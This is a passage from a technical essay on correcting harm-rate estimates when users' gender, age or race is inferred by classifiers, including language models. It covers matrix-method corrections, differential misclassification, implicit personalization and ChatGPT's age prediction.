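The paper concludes that the models inferred gender most reliably, but these figures don't support that. They also don't show that age is easier to infer than gender. The "adult" band covered ages 25 to 64, and "middle class" merged three of the survey's five categories, so a model could score well on age or class by always giving the most common answer.

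In the appendix, o3's accuracy for gender ranged from 59% to 79%, depending on the wording of the request and whether it contained a username or a link. This result matters more for planning a correction, because it shows that a confusion matrix applies only to a particular combination of model and prompt. Changing either one calls for a new validation.

To see which cues the models used, Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 fictitious accounts, of which X suspended 21. GPT-4o and o3 were about 93% accurate on gender for the remaining 27, and generally did better when an account had a profile picture or followed other accounts. Their accuracy on gender was about the same for the suspended accounts, where only the name and picture remained visible. This suggests that they relied mainly on names. With so few accounts, none of these differences was statistically significant.

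Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, measured the cues more directly by giving GPT-5 more and more of 263 X profiles. (GPT-4o handled the last step, with pictures.)

| Information given | Age, six bands | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 35% | 94% | 69% |
| Names and biography | 44% | 94% | 72% |
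| The same and one post | 51% | 95% | 77% |
| The same and three posts | 52% | 97% | 80% |
| The same and profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% |

Most of the model's information about gender comes from the name, while age and race depend much more on the rest of the profile. With matched inputs, GPT-5 also outperformed M3 on these profiles, with 98% versus 94% for gender and 66% versus 51% for age in three bands.

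But I would not use the 98% in a correction, because the validation sample has the car-owner problem: it contains only people who are easy to classify. Yang and colleagues searched for people who had posted about their own birthdays, and dropped anyone whose gender, age or race was unclear from the profile. Their annotators then decided the "true" gender partly from first names, pronouns and selfies, which the model is also given.

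If a classifier were right for 98% of such clear profiles but only 79% of ordinary ones, in both groups, it would estimate a minority's share at 32.6% when the true share was 20%. Correcting that estimate using the 98% accuracy rate would lower it only to 31.9%.

When a classifier has no names or pictures to work from, its overall accuracy can be almost meaningless. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude inferred authors' race from the text of their posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of the authors were White, so labelling everyone White would have been just as accurate. Claude correctly classified 96% of the White authors but was close to chance for every other group.

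### Why a group's size was a suitable target

Even with these difficulties, estimating a share is the easiest use of the correction. The result depends on how many women a classifier misses, but not on which ones. If it misses mainly women who write about football, the matrix corrects the total just as well as if it had missed the same number at random. The estimate involves no second variable that would have to be independent of the classifier's errors.

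In the study by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable label to 75% of the Black voters, either refusing or answering "Unknown". An analyst estimating the Black share of the sample could treat a missing label as one more column in the confusion matrix. Which Black voters went unlabeled would not affect that estimate, but it could affect a comparison of outcomes between groups.

Haiku's "Unknown" answers greatly distorted the estimated difference in average age between White and Black voters. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" were 55 on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters. The true age gap was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years, 4.4 of which came from which voters it labeled. A single confusion matrix cannot correct this error because it contains no information about age.

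An accurate estimate of a group's share does not guarantee an accurate comparison between groups either. One tool in the same study gave each voter a probability of belonging to each group. Adding up these probabilities put the Black share within 0.3 percentage points of the truth, but weighting voters by them understated the gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration by 61%. The errors nearly cancelled in the total, but they still mixed Black and White voters in the comparison.

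Friendships between users raise a related problem because each estimate then depends on two inferred labels. The 2018 procedure corrects the share of friendships within a group by multiplying the error rates for the two friends, which is valid only if the classifier's mistakes about them are independent. *Going beyond accuracy* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2020) explains why friends' errors are often correlated. If "Leslie" is usually a woman's name but mostly a man's in one community, a classifier that infers gender from names will make the same mistake about many people who know each other.

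In simulations by Berry and colleagues, three models classified individuals almost equally well, but their estimates of how much people associate with their own group were off by between 0.8% and 17.6%. Berry and colleagues add that the problem extends to other measures, such as how many people of a given race encounter hate speech in their feeds. That measure is very close to a harm rate by inferred group.

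## How is a harm rate recovered for the true groups?

The harm rate for women, for example, is the number of harmed women divided by the number of women. Both counts are group sizes, so an analyst can apply the correction twice, once to the harmed users and once to all users, and then divide. Epidemiologists call this the matrix method.

### Correct the counts, then divide

Suppose a chatbot has 40,000 women and 60,000 men as users, and 2% of the women and 1% of the men are harmed. A classifier labels 50% of the women and 8% of the men as women. The language model mentioned earlier had similar error rates on anonymised chat logs. For now, assume that every harm label is correct and that the classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed people.

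| | Users | Harmed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40,000 | 800 | 2.00% |
| Men | 60,000 | 600 | 1.00% |
| Classified as women | 24,800 | 448 | 1.81% |
| Classified as men | 75,200 | 952 | 1.27% |

The analyst sees only the last two rows, where the ratio of the harm rates is 1.43 instead of 2. J is 0.50 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.42. On counts, the two-class formula subtracts 8% of the total and divides by J:

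harmed women = (448 − 0.08 × 1,400) / 0.42 = 800

all women = (24,800 − 0.08 × 100,000) / 0.42 = 40,000

That leaves 600 harmed men among 60,000, so the corrected rates are 2% and 1%. With more than two groups, the analyst multiplies the list of harmed-user counts by inferred group by C⁻¹, does the same with the counts of all users, and divides each group's corrected harmed count by its corrected total.

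The division has to come last, because dividing the raw difference of 0.54 percentage points by J gives 1.29 points instead of the true 1. Dividing by J works when the two populations are known and the label being counted is noisy, but here the inferred groups are mixed. Women make up 80.6% of the users classified as women and 26.6% of those classified as men. The inferred groups therefore differ by only 54 points in their share of women, and the raw difference in harm rates is 54% of the true one.

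Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) derive the same inversion for comparing an algorithm's decisions across groups in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. They advise trusting uncorrected figures only when the classifier is good and the true disparity is small. This advice is awkward because analysts usually look for a disparity when they suspect a large one. In their example, the disparities in predicted reoffending were about 0.02 when race was inferred from surnames, but the true disparities were above 0.10.

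### From Barron to Marshall

Barron published the matrix method in 1977 for two-by-two tables of disease and exposure. In a harm comparison, harm replaces disease and group membership replaces exposure. Barron assumed nondifferential error, meaning that the error rate in one variable is the same at every true value of the other. *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (Greenland, 1980) illustrated how such errors in exposure weaken its observed association with disease, as they do in the table above. *Correcting for Misclassification in Two-Way Tables and Matched-Pair Studies* (Greenland and Kleinbaum, 1983) extended the method to differential error, where the rates vary, and to tables with more than two rows or columns.

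Marshall's 1990 version, called the inverse matrix method, needs no matrix inversion because it uses predictive values, which are the shares of each inferred group that belong to each true group. Of the 448 harmed users classified as women, 400 (89.3%) are women, as are 400 (42.0%) of the 952 classified as men. Multiplying each count by its percentage and adding the results gives 800 harmed women. This estimate can't be negative. In simulations reported in *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013), the method was more precise than Barron's.

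But predictive values depend on how common each group is. Women are 57% of the harmed users and 40% of all users, so the predictive values for harmed users differ from the overall ones even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both. Applying the overall values, 80.6% and 26.6%, to the harmed users would give about 614 harmed women instead of 800, and a ratio of 1.17, which is further from the true ratio than the raw 1.43.

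The choice of method also affects how the company should draw the validation sample. Greenland and Kleinbaum warned that a study's error rates may not match the population's if the study's design fixes the distribution of the misclassified variable. If the company asks 500 users classified as women and 500 classified as men for their gender, the answers give the right overall predictive values. But the sample contains far too many users classified as women, so the sensitivity calculated from it would be about 75% instead of 50%.

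### Two noisy labels

So far only the group label has been wrong. In drug trials, researchers know who received the drug but may misjudge who responded. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, correct the results of a sildenafil (Viagra) trial in which a questionnaire classified 54 of 112 men on the drug and 16 of 115 on placebo as responders. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 88%, the corrected numbers are 47.7 and 2.6, and the ratio of the response rates rises from 3.5 to 18.8. Small changes in specificity change this ratio a lot, to about 39 at 87% and about 13 at 89%, because nearly all the placebo responders are probably false positives. Analysts face the same problem when they correct rates of rare harms.

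When both labels are noisy, the analyst needs two confusion matrices, C for the group and D for harm, each with a column for every true class. Let P be the true table, with groups as rows and harm status as columns, and M the observed one. Then

M = C P Dᵀ

C moves users between the rows and D moves them between the columns. Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns swapped, which the rules of matrix multiplication require. Undoing both steps gives

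P = C⁻¹ M (Dᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose the harm labeller in the base example has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99.5%. It flags 900 women (704 of the 800 harmed and 196 of the 39,200 unharmed) and 825 men. After the group classifier has mixed them, the observed table is:

| | Flagged as harmed | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as women | 516 | 24,284 | 24,800 |
| Classified as men | 1,209 | 73,991 | 75,200 |

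The raw rates are now 2.08% and 1.61%, a ratio of 1.29. Applying C⁻¹ to the first column gives 900 flagged women and 825 flagged men, or 2.25% and 1.375% of the true groups. Applying the standard Rogan-Gladen correction to each group then corrects for errors in the harm label. The corrected rate is (0.0225 + 0.995 − 1) / 0.875 = 2% for women and, by the same formula, 1% for men. Correcting the harm label first gives the same answer.

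### Five conditions

The two-label formula returns the true table only if five conditions hold:

1. The group error is nondifferential by harm, so that the classifier recognises harmed women as women exactly as often as unharmed women, and likewise for men.
2. The harm error is nondifferential by group, so that the labeller catches the same share of real harms among women as among men and raises false alarms equally often.
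3. The two errors are independent, which means that once a user's true group and true harm status are fixed, a mistake about one makes a mistake about the other neither more nor less likely.
4. The error rates transport, meaning that the rates measured in the validation sample also apply to the log.
5. Both matrices are invertible, which for two classes means that neither classifier has a J of zero.

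Under the first three conditions, four numbers can describe all the errors, a sensitivity and a specificity for each label. In the example, the chance that a harmed woman is both classified as a man and missed by the harm labeller is 0.50 × 0.12, or 6%, if the errors are independent. If both errors tended to happen in short conversations, the chance could be as high as 12%. *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013) gives a general version that drops all three conditions. It needs 12 error probabilities instead of four, all of which have to be estimated from the validation sample.

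Most work on inferred groups assumes the first condition. Zhu and colleagues called it the common assumption of earlier research, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), on detecting features that stand in for a demographic group, still relies on a version of it. The condition can fail in practice. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) compared self-reported race with race inferred from names and addresses in North Carolina car insurance data. Errors in the inferred race varied with an area's make-up and wealth and remained correlated with prices after statistical controls, so the estimated gaps could be too large or too small.

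In a study by Tang and colleagues, correcting under the wrong conditions made the estimate slightly worse than leaving it uncorrected. They studied 916 American women who had taken both a cheap and a reliable test for each of two genital infections. The cheap tests missed about half the cases of one infection and nearly two-thirds of the other. They measured the association between the infections with the odds ratio, which is the odds of having one infection among women with the other, divided by the odds among women without it. They treated a random quarter of the women as the validation sample and used only the cheap tests for the rest.

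| Analysis | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Reliable tests | 3.13 |
| Cheap tests, uncorrected | 4.65 |
| Corrected, assuming conditions 1 to 3 | 4.84 |
| Corrected, assuming only condition 3 | 3.48 |
| Corrected, assuming none of the three | 3.24 |

The raw figure is too high, which would not happen with nondifferential, independent errors, and the standard correction moved it further from the truth. The corrected estimates have wide margins of error, so the change from 4.65 to 4.84 means little by itself. But in 500 simulated datasets modelled on the study, the same correction again did worse on average than no correction. A correction based on a wrong assumption can still be better than none. In another simulation, with differential but independent errors, the true odds ratio was 2.25 and the uncorrected one was typically about 0.76, which reversed the association. A correction that wrongly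 assumed nondifferential error brought it to about 1.8.

### Estimating fairness without individual labels

The most thorough test of this approach to comparing groups is by Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*. They wanted to measure how much more often an algorithm makes a favourable decision, such as granting a loan, for one group than for another when nobody has recorded who belongs to which. They showed that this requires only estimates of group shares. In terms of harm, the identity is

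women's harm rate = women's share of harmed users × overall harm rate / women's share of all users

which in the base example is 57.1% × 1.4% / 40%, or 2%. The overall rate is known, so any quantification method can supply the rest.

Unlike the matrix method, their procedure splits a small auxiliary set, whose members' sensitive attributes are known, by the algorithm's decision and fits a separate estimator to each part. This allows the error rates to differ between people with favourable and unfavourable decisions, so the procedure doesn't need the first condition. The second and third conditions don't arise because the outcome is the algorithm's own decision, which the analyst knows exactly, whereas a harm label can be wrong.

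Fabris and colleagues used three public datasets: Adult (45,222 people from a 1994 US survey, compared by sex), COMPAS (5,278 defendants in Florida, by race) and CreditCard (30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank, by sex). They simulated five difficulties. The first changed the mix of groups in the target data. The second changed the mix in the auxiliary set, as when some groups decline to state their race. The third shrank the auxiliary set to as few as 1,000 people. The last two distorted the data used to train the decision algorithm, one through biased sampling and the other through falsified outcomes.

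The table gives the average error in the estimated difference between the two groups' rates, in percentage points, for the first three difficulties. "Corrected count" is the Rogan-Gladen correction. SLD adds up everyone's predicted probabilities of belonging to the group, adjusts all the probabilities to fit the total, and repeats until the total stops changing.

| Method | Target changed: Adult | Target changed: CreditCard | Auxiliary changed: Adult | Auxiliary changed: CreditCard | Auxiliary reduced: Adult | Auxiliary reduced: CreditCard |
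|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 38.2 | 34.5 | 23.0 | 42.9 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Corrected count | 10.3 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 53.5 | 8.3 | 33.7 |
| Sum of probabilities | 29.9 | 32.5 | 21.3 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Corrected sum of probabilities | 6.1 | 25.9 | 11.2 | 51.2 | 5.5 | 29.9 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

On Adult, where the other survey answers reveal a lot about a person's sex, the correction removed most of the error when the target changed. On CreditCard, where sex is harder to infer, it barely reduced the error in that test and increased it in the other two. This was mainly because the error rates were estimated from small subsets of the auxiliary data, and dividing by a J close to zero magnifies any mistake in them.

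Summing the probabilities did best when the auxiliary set was small but still representative. In that situation, however, an analyst could do just as well by computing the difference in the auxiliary set and assuming that it applied everywhere. (Methods that use predicted probabilities return among the alternatives to the correction.)

Fabris and colleagues recommend SLD, which held up best overall, but its advantage seems to depend on how good the predicted probabilities are. The results above use logistic regression to infer the group. In their appendix, they use a support vector machine instead, and SLD's error on CreditCard with a changed auxiliary set rises from 17 points to 44, while the error of the plain sum of probabilities stays at about 21.

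The errors in the table don't carry over directly to harm rates, because serious harms are much rarer than favourable decisions. Still, a modest error in a group's share can change the conclusion. If the analyst in the base example put women's share of the harmed users at 47% instead of 57%, the ratio of the harm rates would be 1.3 instead of 2. At 67%, the ratio would be 3.0.

Fabris and colleagues also consider how a tool that infers people's ethnicity for a legitimate audit can be misused to single out individuals. They cite a method that combines surnames with addresses. Its designers meant it to measure health care disparities across populations, but others later used it to identify individual borrowers who might qualify for settlements over discriminatory car loans. Even a correct guess can hurt someone who never agreed to it, and a wrong one may misgender them.

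Fabris and colleagues argue that quantification reduces this risk because it can estimate a group's share well from a classifier that is poor at identifying individuals. On the Adult dataset, the corrected sum of probabilities estimated shares well even where the underlying classifier did worse than chance on individuals. Some risk remains, because all the methods they tested begin by guessing about each person, and nothing stops a company from keeping the guesses. One method, SLD, slightly improved the guesses. A more accurate classifier also gives a more precise correction, so an auditor has a reason to build one.

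In a final experiment, they stopped splitting the auxiliary set by decision and used one estimator for everybody, as the matrix method does when it applies a single C to harmed and unharmed users. The corrections were much less accurate, and sometimes worse than the raw count, probably because the algorithm predicted income from the same details that the classifier used to infer sex, such as occupation and working hours. A woman whose details suggested a high income would also have looked more like the men in the data, so the classifier's error rate would have depended on the decision.

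## Why would errors in the inferred group be linked to harm?

In the last experiment by Fabris and colleagues, the decision and the guess about sex drew on the same details, such as occupation and working hours. This overlap is worse in chat logs. If a log contains no names, an analyst can infer a user's gender only from what the user wrote, and any harm happened in the same conversations. The first of the five conditions, that the classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed people, can hold only if whatever misleads the classifier is unrelated to harm.

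### Half of the women labelled as men

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella tested such a classifier on real users. In February 2026 they paid people on the crowdwork platform Clickworker to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The 1,057 users they analysed lived in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190), and had reported their age, gender and country. Clickworker offered only two gender options.

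The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, to remove every message in which users described themselves, such as one beginning "As a single mother". The same model then read each user's remaining messages, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and chose a gender. It therefore worked only from messages that it had already judged to contain no self-description. These are the results:

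| | Labelled as women | Labelled as men | No valid label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |

The model correctly labelled 50% of the women and 89% of the men, and labelled 8% of the men as women. Overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 66% for a program that labels everyone a man. J is 0.42, as in the base example of the previous section, so a correction would multiply chance errors in the observed share by about 2.4.

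Giving the model more text barely helped. It recognised 46% of the women from the first quarter of each history, 51% from half and 50% from the whole. If the errors came from too little evidence, they should have become rarer as the evidence grew. It seems more likely that something about these women's conversations consistently misleads the model, in which case longer histories won't fix the problem.

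The difficulty isn't peculiar to chat either. A subgroup of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories. The model recognised 53% of the women from their ChatGPT messages, 61% from their Google searches and 47% from the videos they had watched. (There were only 38 women in this subgroup, so eight percentage points amount to three people.)

The results for age were worse. The model chose the right band for 69% of users aged 18 to 24, 51% of those aged 25 to 34, and 35% of those aged 35 to 44. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

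Matrix inversion cannot correct the estimate for the 45+ group. If the model never used the label "45+", that label's row in the confusion matrix contains only zeros and the matrix has no inverse. The published precision figures don't rule out that the model gave the label to a few younger people. In that case the matrix might have an inverse, but a rise in the number of users labelled "45+" would be evidence of more young users. Any estimate for the older group would depend on how the model spreads older people over the younger bands, which these data show for only 59 people. Merging everyone over 35 into one band avoids the zeros, but the merged band's error rates would change with its mix of 40-year-olds and 60-year-olds.

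These figures come from one model, Llama 3.3, and from participants who, Zaman and Garimella note, were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Llama 3.3 and may recognise more women. But which women a classifier misses matters more than how many, because harm rates can be corrected even when it misses half of them, though with a wider margin of error.

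### Topics that affect both the guess and the harm

To find out how the model reached its answers, Zaman and Garimella sorted 600 of its written explanations by theme, 200 for each attribute. For gender, the model repeatedly treated technical and financial subjects, such as Linux, programming, cybersecurity and business plans, as signs of a man. In the search histories, it tended to mislabel women who had searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certifications, and men who had looked up romantic Bollywood songs or arts and crafts.

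A language model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer, and the paper doesn't report error rates by topic. But a controlled experiment makes the explanation more credible. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used templates to write 14,000 simulated conversations, changing the user's hobbies, food, drinks and character traits while keeping the rest fixed. They examined how three small open models represented the user internally, partly with a simple classifier trained to predict a demographic group from the numbers inside the model.

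Stereotyped topics changed how all three models represented users who had not described themselves, particularly their gender and race. For gender, the topic could even override what users said about themselves. If a man introduced himself as a man and then asked about clothing design, a model could represent him as a woman.

Harm also varies by topic. *Who's in Charge?* covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare, and under 1% of those about software development.

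Together, these findings suggest that women and men who ask a chatbot about their marriage are both more likely to be harmed than those who ask about Linux, and more likely to be classified as women. The classifier would therefore be right more often about the women and wrong more often about the men. This is an inference, because Zaman and Garimella did not measure harm.

Ordinary logs still contain users' self-descriptions, which probably strengthen the link between classifier errors and harm. A company that uses the full text will recognise more women, because some mention a pregnancy or call themselves someone's wife. But people mostly say such things when discussing health or family, so the classifier would improve most on the kinds of conversation in which harm is more common.

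The base example shows how this produces differential error. It has 40,000 women and 60,000 men, of whom 2% and 1% come to harm, and the harm labels are correct. Suppose half of each group mainly discusses personal matters and the other half technical ones, with these invented rates:

| | Users | Harmed | Chance of the label "woman" | Harmed and labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, personal topics | 20,000 | 500 | 70% | 350 |
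| Women, technical topics | 20,000 | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Men, personal topics | 30,000 | 500 | 14% | 70 |
| Men, technical topics | 30,000 | 100 | 2% | 2 |

Within each row, the classifier's error rates are the same for harmed and unharmed users. Over all topics, it still labels 50% of the women and 8% of the men as women. But among harmed users, it labels 440 of the 800 women (55%) and 72 of the 600 men (12%) as women. Harm rates for women of 2.5% on personal topics and 1.5% on technical ones are enough to produce the five-point gap between 50% and 55%. That is a much smaller difference between topics than the one in the Claude data.

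### How the correction makes the estimate worse

The analyst now sees 512 harmed users among the 24,800 people labelled as women, and 888 among the 75,200 labelled as men. The raw harm rates are 2.06% and 1.18%, with a ratio of 1.75 where the true ratio is 2. Applying the correction with the overall error rates gives

harmed women = (512 − 0.08 × 1,400) / 0.42 = 952

which is 2.38% of the 40,000 women. That leaves 448 harmed men, or 0.75% of the 60,000 men. The corrected ratio is 3.2, much further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The difference between the rates fares no better: it is 0.88 percentage points before correction and 1.63 after, and the true value is 1.

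The analyst's mistake is to apply the overall error rates to harmed users, for whom the rates are slightly different. The overall rates in the confusion matrix are exact, and the same formula correctly gives 40,000 women when applied to all users.

To see why a small difference has such a large effect, let d₁ be the extra share of harmed women whom the classifier labels as women, compared with women overall, and d₂ the same for harmed men. If H₁ and H₂ are the true numbers of harmed women and men, the observed count is (Se + d₁) × H₁ + (1 − Sp + d₂) × H₂. Putting this into the correction gives

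estimated harmed women = H₁ + (d₁ × H₁ + d₂ × H₂) / J

In the example, the numerator is 0.05 × 800 + 0.04 × 600, or 64 people. The raw count also includes these 64, but the correction divides them by 0.42, which adds 152 extra women to the estimated number harmed.

Another advantage of the raw figures is that two of their errors partly cancel. Mixing men and women in each inferred group brings the two harm rates closer together, while the link between topic and harm pushes them apart. The correction removes the first error but magnifies the second.

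The other combinations below give different results, though they all keep the overall error rates at 50% and 8% and the total number of harmed users at 1,400.

| Harmed women labelled as women | Harmed men labelled as women | True ratio | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 55% | 12% | 2 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| 45% | 4% | 2 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 66% | 13% | 2 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
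| 55% | 12% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The third row describes a harm that is more common in technical conversations, such as losing files after running a chatbot's faulty code. For this harm, the correction improves the estimate a little but leaves it far too low.

In the fourth row, harm is eight times as common in personal conversations as in technical ones, which is roughly the contrast in *Who's in Charge?*. The invented chances of being labelled a woman are unchanged. After correction, women would appear to face more than seven times men's risk.

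The last row may be the most worrying. Women and men are harmed equally often there, but the raw figures already show a moderate disparity. The correction doubles it, so a careful analyst would report a 50% higher harm rate for women and believe that the classifier's errors had been dealt with.

None of these calculations produces a negative rate or any other impossible result that would alert the analyst. The validation sample is also unlikely to reveal the problem unless someone designs it to. Among 1,000 randomly chosen women, about 20 would have been harmed, and the classifier would recognise 11 of them on average instead of 10. Because harm is rare, the overall sensitivity is almost no guide to the sensitivity among harmed women. The classifier could recognise none of the 800 harmed women and 51% of the others, and still have an overall sensitivity of 50%.

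### Chatbots that act on their own guess

The classifier in these examples does not affect the answers users receive. But a chatbot may also infer a user's attributes and adjust its answers to match, which researchers call implicit personalization. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that users a model infers to be men receive longer and more detailed answers than those it infers to be women.

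Classification errors can also be linked to harm because the chatbot and the analyst's classifier work from the same text. A woman whose messages lead the classifier to label her a man may have given the chatbot the same impression. If the chatbot's answers depend on that impression, her risk of harm may too. Restricting the comparison to users who discuss the same topic would not remove this link.

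Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether hints of a user's race, gender or age change a model's output. They compared pairs of conversations on the same subjects, one of which contained hints such as cultural references or food. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. Across nine kinds of hint and five models, with 50 pairs for each, the recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations. Hints that the user was Black or a child affected all five models, and hints that the user was White affected none.

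They also measured how much the hints changed the models' internal calculations. Larger internal changes generally came with larger shifts in the recommendations, at least for hints that had a strong effect. Removing the component associated with a hint often suppressed the shift, though this worked better for some models and attributes than for others. This is evidence that the models' internal response to a hint causes the change in recommendations.

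A wrong impression can also persist from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to give accounts political opinions without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The answers followed the implied politics, mentioning "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican profile and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic one. The study was small and qualitative, but it suggests that a chatbot with memory could apply one mistaken inference to everything a person later asks.

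These experiments measured film choices and vocabulary, and most used small models, so they don't show how much harm implicit personalization causes. If it did affect harm, it could badly distort the correction. As an extreme case, suppose the risk depends only on the gender the chatbot infers, so that 2% of the users it treats as women are harmed and 1% of those it treats as men. Suppose also that the analyst's classifier makes the same guesses as the chatbot, with the usual error rates of 50% and 8%.

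Half of the women then face the lower risk, so women's true harm rate is 1.5%. Men's is 1.08%, so the true ratio is 1.4. The raw ratio between the inferred groups is 2. The correction raises it to 4.6 because it attributes the whole difference between those groups to true gender and assumes that mislabelling has hidden part of the gender difference.

In this case, the raw figures correctly measure how people fare when the chatbot treats them as women or as men. A company checking whether its chatbot discriminates may care more about that than about the difference between actual women and men. But it should decide which of the two to measure before choosing a method, because a correction designed for one will give wrong figures for the other.

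The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Harmed women will be easier to recognise than other women if a chatbot gives worse answers to anyone it takes for a woman, but harder to recognise if the harm comes from mistaking them for men. A woman with symptoms of a heart attack might then get advice based on how men usually experience one. Topic and personalization could therefore push the estimate in opposite directions within the same log.

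### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT is designed to act on a guess about the user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) describes a model that estimates whether each account on ChatGPT's consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and longer-term patterns of use. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about.

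If the model predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also applies these restrictions when the prediction is uncertain. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed these accounts in a separate version of the product, which its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes as having stronger safety protections and more parental controls.

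The age predictions are sometimes wrong, in either direction. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time in testing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck with the restrictions meant for teenagers.

Minors whom the system misses keep the adult version, so they see more of the content that the teenage version reduces. Suppose that 4% of minors come to harm in the adult version and 2% in the teenage one, and that the system recognises 88% of minors. Out of 10,000 minors, it recognises 8,800, of whom 176 come to harm, and misses 1,200, of whom 48 come to harm. Its sensitivity is therefore 88% for minors overall but only 79% for harmed minors, since it recognises 176 of the 224.

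An analyst who used these predictions as the inferred group would undercount the harm. Leaving aside adults mistaken for minors, the correction divides 176 by 0.88 and gets 200 harmed minors, or 2%, which is the harm rate among the minors who had the protections. This would be right only if the 1,200 minors the classifier missed were harmed at the same rate, but they were at greater risk because they lacked the protections.

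It is less certain that the teenage version is safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested teenagers' accounts before and after the August launch, using 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The underlying model may have changed between the two tests, and the institute did not run the same comparison on adult accounts. If the teenage version were more harmful in some respect, the sensitivity for harmed minors would be too high instead of too low, and the first condition would still fail.

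The institute also tried to trigger the age prediction. Over seven days, its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts about locker combinations, middle-school homework and similar topics. In some messages, they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

A week may be too short to test a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and a handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate. But the test shows that replacing predictions with the age users gave at registration wouldn't solve the problem. A 13-year-old who registers as 19 has the wrong age in the account data and, if the system doesn't notice, is as exposed to harmful content as an adult.

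Errors can also become linked to harm when people are able to correct their label. Adults can remove the restrictions by proving their age with a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age. Those who want the restricted content have the most reason to do this. The adults who remain mislabelled will therefore tend to have little interest in it, and they probably come to harm at a different rate from other adults.

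### When the assumption is reasonable

Classification errors need not be linked to harm. If a security failure exposed the data of a randomly chosen tenth of all users, every classifier would satisfy the first condition, because the harm would be unrelated to what people wrote. Comparing women and men within a single topic removes much of the topic effect. In the table of personal and technical conversations, correcting each topic separately would recover the true numbers of harmed women and men, but would require error rates for each topic.

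The assumption is most plausible when gender is inferred from first names. People usually get their first names long before they talk to a chatbot, and a name lookup makes the same guess about a woman called Leslie whether she asks about her marriage or Linux. If women with typical and untypical names face the same risk of harm, the lookup recognises harmed and unharmed women equally often, and the correction works even if the lookup misses many women.

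That last requirement is plausible for many harms, but it can fail because names carry information about country, language, ethnicity and age. The earlier lookup has a sensitivity of 80% because it correctly classifies 95% of the two-thirds of women with well-covered names and 50% of the rest. Suppose the chatbot works less well in the languages of the women with poorly covered names, so that 3% of them are harmed, compared with 1.5% of the other women. The overall harm rate for women is still 2%, but the lookup correctly classifies only 72.5% of harmed women.

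If the lookup also labels 10% of men as women, whether or not they were harmed, the raw ratio of harm rates in the base example's population is about 1.4 and the corrected ratio is about 1.6, while the true ratio is still 2. The correction removes only part of the error here, whereas with the text classifier it made the estimate much worse.

A chatbot can also respond to the name itself, if it appears in the conversation or in the chatbot's memory. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite research in which users with names from some cultures received more stereotyped answers than others. In the car insurance data that Xin, Hooker and Huang examined, errors in race inferred from names and addresses were correlated with prices. Addresses may explain much of that correlation, since insurers often set prices by area, and an analyst who uses only first names avoids that problem. The assumption still needs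 to be checked against users whose true group and harm status are both known.

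## What if the harm label is wrong too?

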